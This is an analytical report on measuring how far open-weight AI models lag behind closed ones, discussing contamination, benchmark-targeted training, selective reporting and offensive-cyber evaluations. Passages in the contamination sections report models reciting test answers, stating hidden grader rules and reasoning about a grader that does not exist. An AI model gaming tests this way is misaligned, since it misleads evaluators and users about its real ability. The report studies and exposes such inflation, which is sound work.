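Ergo's lag at release and its lag on December 3 are almost the same only because Amazon had released it two days before that date. Ergo was 111 days further behind at its release than K3.1 Pro had been at its own, and 84 days further behind on December 3. The lag at release is better for comparing how quickly developers catch up, because it doesn't penalise a developer for releasing first, while the lag on a common date better describes what people could download that day.

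Lags measured at release understate the usual gap, because each model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out. In Epoch AI's table, by the strict rule, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind at release and 255 days behind on the day before Kimi K2.6 replaced it. The daily average includes those later days.

### Why trend lines are dangerous

In mid-2026, a chart circulated on social media showing that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the chart and extended it until the lag reached zero, around December 3. The prediction was partly a joke, and Dborin explained why it would probably fail.

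It did fail. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka used a different index from Dborin, but a lag of three months is far from zero.

Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it grew moderately. The falling line was therefore weak evidence about capabilities outside coding.

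The date when a line reaches zero also depends heavily on where the line starts and ends. yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, the narrowest, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. A line from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026, but ending the line at GLM-5.2 instead moves that date to March 2027, more than six months later.

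A straight line also doesn't account for a follower gaining less from the leader's ideas as the gap closes, as in Gan's model of two rival countries. Extended past zero, the line would predict that open-weight models will move ahead of closed ones and keep increasing their lead.

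## How do contamination and training for the test change the lag?

A model can score higher on a test than its ability warrants. When an open-weight model does this, it seems to match a more recent closed model than it really does, so the measured lag is too short.

One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on text from the web, which includes many tests and their answers. Another cause is benchmark-targeted training, which means training a model on tasks made to resemble a known test. This raises the score on that test more than general ability, even if the training data contains no questions from the test.

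*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls these two practices "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing". Papers differ on the boundary between them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts it as contamination to train a model on a random half of a benchmark and test it on the other half. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that for GPT-2 Large, training on data similar to the test was often as beneficial as training on the test itself.

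The distinction matters for the lag because contamination and training for the test have different remedies. Withholding a test's questions prevents contamination, but a developer who knows the subject and format can still write similar tasks and train on those. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also concludes that a private test set prevents only one of the ways a score can be inflated.

### How can researchers tell?

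The most direct check is to write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For the paper, people wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which the researchers kept private.

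Making the new test as difficult as the old one is hard, but necessary, because a lower score on harder questions would not be evidence of contamination. The team matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a set of five were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two old models trained only on data from before 2021, also did about equally well on both tests.

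Some later models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems. Drops were common in the Phi and Mistral families and in some Llama models, most of them open-weight, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. A lag measured on GSM8K in 2024 would therefore have been too short.

Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that a sufficiently capable model can probably solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. The closed developers may instead have filtered their data more carefully, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If capability is the explanation, the same contaminated data inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's, and the measured lag shrinks even when both developers were equally careless.

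Contamination did not explain all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

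A more recent test, MaxxBench, changes existing tasks instead of writing new ones. It starts from DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 software tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of them in October 2026. Qin and colleagues reran the comparison on two open-weight models:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Drop |
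|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops are harder to interpret than those on GSM1k, because the changes may have made the tasks harder. Estimating the effect on the lag would also require the drop for closed models, which Qin and colleagues did not test. Most of Moonshot's progress on such tasks seems real. K3.1 Pro solved 68 percent even on altered tasks, while the earlier Kimi K2.6 solved 24 percent of DeepSWE, as VentureBeat reported in May 2026, although the test conditions were not identical.

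Researchers can also compare models whose training data ends before a test's publication with models whose data ends later. The earlier models cannot have learned from the published questions. Later models are usually more capable, so a higher score alone is not evidence of contamination. But if they do better on the test than their other results would predict, they have probably seen it or trained for it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test that stayed off the public web until release, and also compares models with different training cut-offs to look for remaining contamination.

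### Models that recite the test

A model's output sometimes reveals that it was trained on test questions. Qin and colleagues gave four open-weight base models, which had not yet had post-training, a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with the reference solutions. In one case it copied a spelling mistake.

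The team then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for recited questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment understates ERNIE's ability, since the model could presumably have solved some of the recited questions unaided. But the reversal shows that one badly contaminated model can distort a lag estimate even if every other developer was careful, because the highest-scoring model sets the open-weight frontier.

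Contamination can also appear in later training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks and checks their work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part piece of music but does not specify the vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them. Raschka put K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the closed frontier, so this result is a reason to check that lag on fresh tests.

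Closed models can also reproduce parts of tests from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in a popular programming test, for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini gave the details of one bug fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier.

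OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a less contaminated test may still be flawed.

A model may have trained on the test even if it doesn't recite any of it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can hide signs of earlier contamination. It also found that training an advanced reasoning model on worked answers to test questions left little evidence that existing detectors could find.

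### Turning inflated points into months

The number of months that inflation removes from the lag depends on how fast the closed frontier is rising:

months removed = (inflation of the open-weight score − inflation of the closed score) / frontier's gain per month

From August 2025 to April 2026, the best ECI score rose by about one point a month, from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. At that rate, if an open-weight model's ECI is two points too high and the closed models' scores are accurate, its measured lag will be about two months too short. For example, a model that seems four months behind is really about six months behind.

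If the closed models' scores are also two points too high, the errors cancel and the measured lag is correct. If the closed models' scores are three points too high, the measured lag is a month too long. Showing that the measured lag is too short therefore requires evidence that open-weight models' scores are more inflated than closed models' scores, not just that they are inflated.

The same inflation distorts the measured lag more on a test where progress is slow. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, or one percentage point a month. At that rate, three points of extra inflation in an open-weight model's score would make its lag look three months shorter. On a test where the frontier gains five points a month, the same three points would shorten the measured lag by less than three weeks.

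For a single model, the formula can be far off because the frontier rises in steps. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. By the strict rule it was 153 days behind, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release. If its score was one point too high, the lag would not change, because 150.6 is still above every closed model before Gemini 3 Pro. If its score was two points too high, GPT-5 would have been ahead of it, and the lag would be counted from GPT-5's release, making it 256 days, or 103 days longer.

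An index like the ECI usually reduces the effect of contamination, because a model that has memorised one of many benchmarks gains less on the index than on that benchmark. Combining benchmarks offers little protection if a developer has trained for most of them.

### Public and private tests give different lags

In May 2026 the team behind the WeirdML benchmark published *How far behind are open models?* on the forum LessWrong. The study measured the lag separately on 9 public and 8 private benchmarks. It used the threshold method, timing how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached first, and got about 110 datapoints.

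The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the similar trends suggest that public benchmarks still reflect real ability, even if they understate the lag. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results for the period since July 2024.

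The threshold method requires someone to judge which datapoints to discard because an important model went untested. The team gave most of this work to Claude Opus 4.7, which rejected a datapoint if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. The team then reviewed these judgements and overruled some, each time accepting a datapoint that Claude had rejected.

Missing models could still bias the result. Benchmarks typically cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so missing models are more likely to have made the measured lag too long than too short. One reader pointed out that METR's most recent result for a Chinese model dated from November 2025. Claude's developer also makes some of the closed models in the comparison, although the team published Claude's reasons so others can check them.

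The data consist of about 110 datapoints spread over 17 benchmarks and several years, so there are few for estimating the current lag on either kind of test. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the models' own developers. The measured lag doubles from public to private tests, but the exact number of months is less certain.

### Does contamination explain the difference?

The WeirdML team infers that open-weight developers leave some test data in their training sets, train for the tests, or both. Other explanations would produce a similar difference:

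| Possible explanation | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models have more inflated scores on public tests | The public lag is too short |
| Private tests measure different skills | Each lag may be right for its own skills |
| Outside companies run open-weight models badly on private tests | The private lag is too long |
| Closed developers have seen some private tests | The private lag is too long |

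The private and public tests measure quite different skills. WeirdML asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code, while several of the public tests consist of multiple-choice questions. In the study's breakdown by subject, the lag was longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the longer lag could reflect secrecy, the subject, or both. A pair like GSM8K and GSM1k avoids this problem because both tests measure the same skill.

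Other reports of poor results on unfamiliar tests have the same weakness. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3's advertised coding scores were at the level of GPT-5.6, but that on most of LatchBio's biology tests it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before K3. K3 also spent much of its reasoning on a "grader" even when there was none, which suggests training for tests. But a model can be better at coding than at biology without its coding scores being inflated. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are freshly written, GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent and Kimi K2.6 solved 24 percent, according to VentureBeat. However, Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, scored 39 percent on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, so large drops are not limited to open-weight models and may partly reflect harder tasks.

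Poor hosting would make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who don't want to send private questions to a Chinese developer's own service use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI (for its FrontierMath test) all do this. A host can introduce hard-to-detect bugs that slightly lower a model's performance. Comparing several hosts helps, but the study does not measure how much performance the models lost. Epoch AI's table has two entries for Kimi K2.5, one of them run by the hosting company Fireworks, but gives both the same combined ECI, so it doesn't show the size of the loss either.

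Developers' access to private tests is better documented. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The public cannot download the private questions in two other benchmarks, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, but evaluators send those questions to commercial services during testing. The developer of a closed model receives them because the model runs on its servers, whereas an open-weight model can run on an outside host, which keeps the questions from its developer.

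If closed developers had trained on these questions, their models would have crossed the thresholds too early and the measured private lag would be too long. The study has no evidence that any of them did, but half of its private benchmarks (two FrontierMath sets and two ARC-AGI sets) carry this risk. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar risk when they sent GSM1k to closed models, so they kept a few extra problems out of the test in case the rest leaked.

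### What WeirdML adds

WeirdML can help check whether access to private tests could explain the whole difference, because the study lists no special access to it. The same team runs every model under the same conditions. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported WeirdML results on 19 tasks up to the summer of 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out. Models usually had five separate runs per task, with five attempts per run, and the team averaged the best accuracy from each run.

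Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview then performed much better than earlier closed models. Neither DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, nor its improved version of May 2025 caught up with the closed reasoning models. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, open-weight models still had not matched o1's advance.

An open-weight model passed o1 on the ECI while the best open-weight models were still behind on WeirdML. By July 25, 2025, Qwen3-235B Thinking had an ECI of 145.8, compared with 142.8 for o1, which OpenAI had released 220 days earlier.

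Special access to a test cannot explain this result, but poor hosting or a real difference in skill could. The result is also weak support for the 2026 study, because WeirdML is one of that study's eight private benchmarks and the same people produced both. Interconnects also lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. It says that leading Chinese laboratories presumably focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed ones do, but that their models are genuinely strong and overfitting alone does not explain their scores.

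Several causes probably contribute to the current difference. GSM1k showed more inflation in open-weight models than in the leading closed ones, and the recited tests show that serious contamination continues. But GSM1k dates from 2024, and the 2026 studies of altered and recited tests did not compare the two groups. Nobody has measured how much of the current difference comes from inflation. At roughly one ECI point a month, inflation would have to add about four points more to open-weight models' scores than to closed models' to explain the whole difference.

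Even private tests may make the lag look too short. The WeirdML team speculates that open-weight models are further behind on real work, because developers train on the kinds of easily checked tasks that all benchmarks tend to contain. Closed developers may also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

Epoch AI now acknowledges part of this problem. In an early version of its page on the four-month estimate, the first limitation listed was the models it had to leave out. The first limitation is now the weaker results of open-weight models on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the developers of these models may work harder to raise public scores. It does not say how many months this might add to the lag. Adding the four-month difference between public and private tests would probably overcorrect, since hosting, access and the choice of skills may explain some of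 that difference.

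## How does the choice of tests and test conditions change the lag?

A developer can make a model look closer to the frontier by choosing which results to publish, without inflating any score. Independent evaluators also have to choose tests and decide how to run them, and their choices can change the measured lag by months too.

### Launch tables

A developer usually releases a model with a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. The developer picks the tests, the rivals and the settings, and readers don't see the comparisons it left out.

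Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the launch figures for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). On CyberGym, a test involving known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, it finished behind both. Z.ai released both results, but if it had released only the first, GLM-5.3 would have appeared to have no lag. CyberGym is also a poor test for ranking the best models. Epoch AI suspected in June 2026 that it was essentially saturated, meaning leading models already scored about as high as the test allows.

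Independent tests support some launch claims and contradict others. Moonshot's table showed Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison notes that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, between GPT-6 Astra's 53 and Opus 5.5's 58. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its earlier GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate programs from one programming language to another.

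### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should therefore win 64 percent of the votes.

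*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using data on two million of these contests. It found that the site let a few developers test many private versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. Just before releasing its open-weight Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions competing on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

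Publishing only the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error for the identical copies were about plus or minus 21 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true level. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one gains more, but part of that gain reflects real differences in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place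 and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so their experiments with real votes are a safer guide.

The site also did not guarantee that the public could use the version on its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite press coverage of this problem with Llama 4 Maverick. A match should count only if people can download the model that earned the score.

Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena probably made Meta's lag look too short, but other practices on the site worked against open-weight developers. Closed developers received about 61 percent of the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. In one experiment, raising the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent lifted the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Chatbot Arena may therefore overstate the lag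 of an open-weight developer with little data and no private testing. Several of the researchers behind these findings disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own open-weight models on the leaderboard.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Government evaluators have no model to promote, but their results still depend on the kind of test. For its July 2026 estimate, AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and a group of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing long attacks. The main range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

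| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If the test had ended at step 11, the measured lag would have been four months instead of almost seven.

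AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. It also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer of them. AISI's internal tests found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the newer range overlaps with this one and is based on a single leading model.

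AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in July also shows how much the matching rule matters. According to NIST, K3 reached step 17 of the long attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3 is clearly behind if the rule is based on average progress, but it has caught up if the rule requires only one completed attack.

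In December, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about equal to Claude Mythos 5 on three ranges with stronger defences, and concluded that the lag had "broadly held". AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June 2026, four to five months before K3.1 Pro. The models completed too few attacks to show that they are equal. On one range, K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent for K3.1 Pro and from 3 to 56 percent for Mythos 5. Neither model finished the hardest range, so completions there can't show a difference between them either.

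### Is the lag longer for hacking than for general ability?

Epoch AI and CAISI reached opposite answers on whether the lag is longer in hacking than in general capability. Barry puts the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index at six to seven months, while Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for general capability in early 2026. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) to be similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking, so the lag was six months overall and four months in hacking.

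Part of the disagreement comes from when each lag was measured. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores used for the cyber estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Counting from Mythos Preview's release on April 7, GLM-5.3 was about six and a half months behind on October 23. But Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, only about four months after Mythos Preview. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, also measured at release, is the same.

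The two indexes also contain different tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks for its original cyber index, while CAISI's cyber score for GLM-5.2 draws on two current benchmarks and two older ones. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

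Developers can also influence the lag in a particular field. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability. If the reduction worked, K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is a weaker indicator of what Moonshot can build.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason why hacking skills might spread more slowly. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trains its model on Claude's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. This could explain K3's results, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, which suggests that hacking skills don't always lag further behind.

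### Other fields

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the apparent lag can vary between tests of a single model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

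On the first two tests, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8, so a lag based on them would be close to zero. But all three models score so near the maximum on the mathematics test that it could hardly show a difference between them. The last two tests leave more room for differences to show, and GLM-5.2 is well behind on both. Its result on PortBench, which is unpublished, fits the longer lags that *How far behind are open models?* found on private benchmarks.

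Mozilla compared Kimi K3 with closed models by type of work. K3 debuted first on a website-building leaderboard where people vote without knowing which model they are judging. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on professional tasks graded by experts, which on the usual scale means winning about 63 percent of comparisons. Companies that sell models ran most of these tests, so Mozilla's comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the results tables that companies publish when they launch a model.

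### Test conditions

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. K3.1 Pro can be set to low, medium or max. Comparing an open-weight model on low with a closed one on its highest setting would exaggerate the lag. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum effort.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study by Lyptus Research that measured time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) on hacking tasks. For GPT-5.3 Codex the horizon was 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, it rose to 10.5 hours. Since 2024 this measure has doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

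5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

The study put the open-weight GLM-5 only 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, a lag so short that giving one side a larger budget could change it by more than 5.7 months. Some of the gain came from letting the model retry tasks it had failed while still counting its earlier successes.

The lag may hardly change if all the models get a larger token budget. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

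Equal token budgets can still mean very different costs. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

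1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 71 attempts 97 percent of the time. A lag measured at equal cost could therefore be much shorter than one measured at equal tokens. But extra attempts don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and a real attacker might be caught after the first few.

The same formula shows why evaluators need to count attempts consistently. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index score a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has a 72 percent chance of at least one success in 12, and a model that succeeds on 20 percent has a 93 percent chance. Allowing more attempts can therefore make the difference between a reliable model and an unreliable one look smaller.

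A model working on a long task also needs agent software, which lets it use tools and shows it the results. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in agent software, instructions and token budget. Combining CAISI's score for an open-weight model with a developer's own score for a closed one would therefore probably overstate the lag. Even a short instruction can change scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

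AISI did not optimize its setup for each open-weight model, and says it probably underestimated these models slightly. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models in the December comparison used the same agent setup.

Refusals can distort the lag in either direction, because a model that declines a task scores zero on it, whatever its ability. AISI and CAISI therefore tested the leading American models without the external safeguards that developers apply to the public versions. This is the right way to compare what each developer can build, but it overstates the lag for someone limited to public versions. An open-weight model that refuses nothing may be more useful to them than a stronger closed model that blocks their requests. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks in December.

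General indexes sometimes instead score systems as customers get them, including fallbacks to other models. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are of this kind. If a weaker model answers some of the questions, the closed system's score falls and the lag looks shorter.

Who runs the test also matters, partly because outside hosts can degrade an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Even so, scores from one organisation can differ between reports. CAISI's assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, while its joint test with AISI listed 24 percent. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in the joint test, so its lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points using the joint test's score for GLM-5.2 and almost 11 using the score from CAISI's assessment.

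### Using new tests for each generation

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that no single set of tests can measure the lag over several years. They divide the history of language models into three periods and give each its own tests. For each test, they set the best score in the period to 100 and scale the other models' scores to match. A model's overall score is the average across the tests. They then measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of the period:

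| Period | Tests include | Closed model | Matching open-weight model | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months start with GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude from these figures that the catch-up time halves with each generation.

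One reason to change the tests is that old ones saturate, as CAISI's mathematics scores show, and a saturated test makes every lag look short. Epoch AI found that saturation had hidden a real difference between closed models. Mythos Preview seemed no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking partly because both scored near the top on many of the tests people first used to compare them. New tests are also closer to what people currently use models for.

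But three periods provide only two comparisons, and both depend on which models and tests the researchers chose. They acknowledge that their choice of leading models is subjective and say they chose tests by personal taste and popularity. They also tried GPT-5.2 as the reference model for the agentic period, and GLM-5.2 took six months to match it. With that choice, the lag fell by 29 percent from the reasoning period's 8.5 months, rather than by half.

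The researchers preferred Opus 4.5 as the starting model because most experts think it began the period, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the researchers' own tests. Their choice of starting model reflects how useful people found it, but they used only test scores to decide which later model matched it. Usefulness and test scores can rank models differently. For example, Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched 37 days after Claude Fable 5's release, scored higher than Fable 5 on the agentic tests, but the researchers still prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

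Other reasonable choices change the earlier periods too. In the first period, the researchers say DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, with a score of 94.1 to 95.5. That took about seven and a half months. In the second, the original DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index after 4.3 months. A series of 7.5, 4.3 and 6 months shows no halving, though it mixes two sets of tests.

Scaling each test to the best score so far can also change the date on which an open-weight model counts as matching a closed one. Suppose a closed model scores 12 on a hard test and 80 on an easy one, while an open-weight model scores 10 and 90. If the best scores so far are 20 and 100, dividing by them gives both models an average of 70%. If a later model then scores 40 on the hard test, the closed model's average falls to 55% and the open-weight model's to 57.5%. The open-weight model is now ahead, although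 neither model's original scores have changed.

With an index that links old and new tests, such as the ECI, researchers don't have to choose where one period ends and the next begins. But using one requires assuming that very different skills fit on one scale. Measuring the lag separately for each period is better for finding how long others took to copy a particular advance, such as reasoning models. It gives weaker evidence that copying is getting faster, because some advances may be easier to copy than others.

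### Measuring the lag by task length

Mozilla's estimate of about 4.4 months avoids changing the unit of measurement from one generation to the next. It uses METR's time horizons. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". It finds that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the closed time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The lag follows from those two numbers:

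lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also presents this time gap as the time open-weight models need to reach the level of today's closed models, but the time needed depends on how fast open-weight models are improving. In Mozilla's data, their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, so they would need only about 3.1 months.

If both trends continued, the lag would shrink from 4.4 months to zero in about 11 months, and open-weight models would then move ahead. This prediction has the same weakness as the straight lines that others have drawn through lag charts. The faster open-weight trend may also depend on only a few models, given how out of date METR's results for Chinese models were in May 2026.

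Time horizons also depend on the field. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, while Lyptus Research found a horizon of about 3 hours on hacking tasks. The 4.4-month lag therefore applies to the mostly software-related work that METR tests, and could be different for other work of the same length.

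## Why do published estimates of the open-versus-closed lag disagree?

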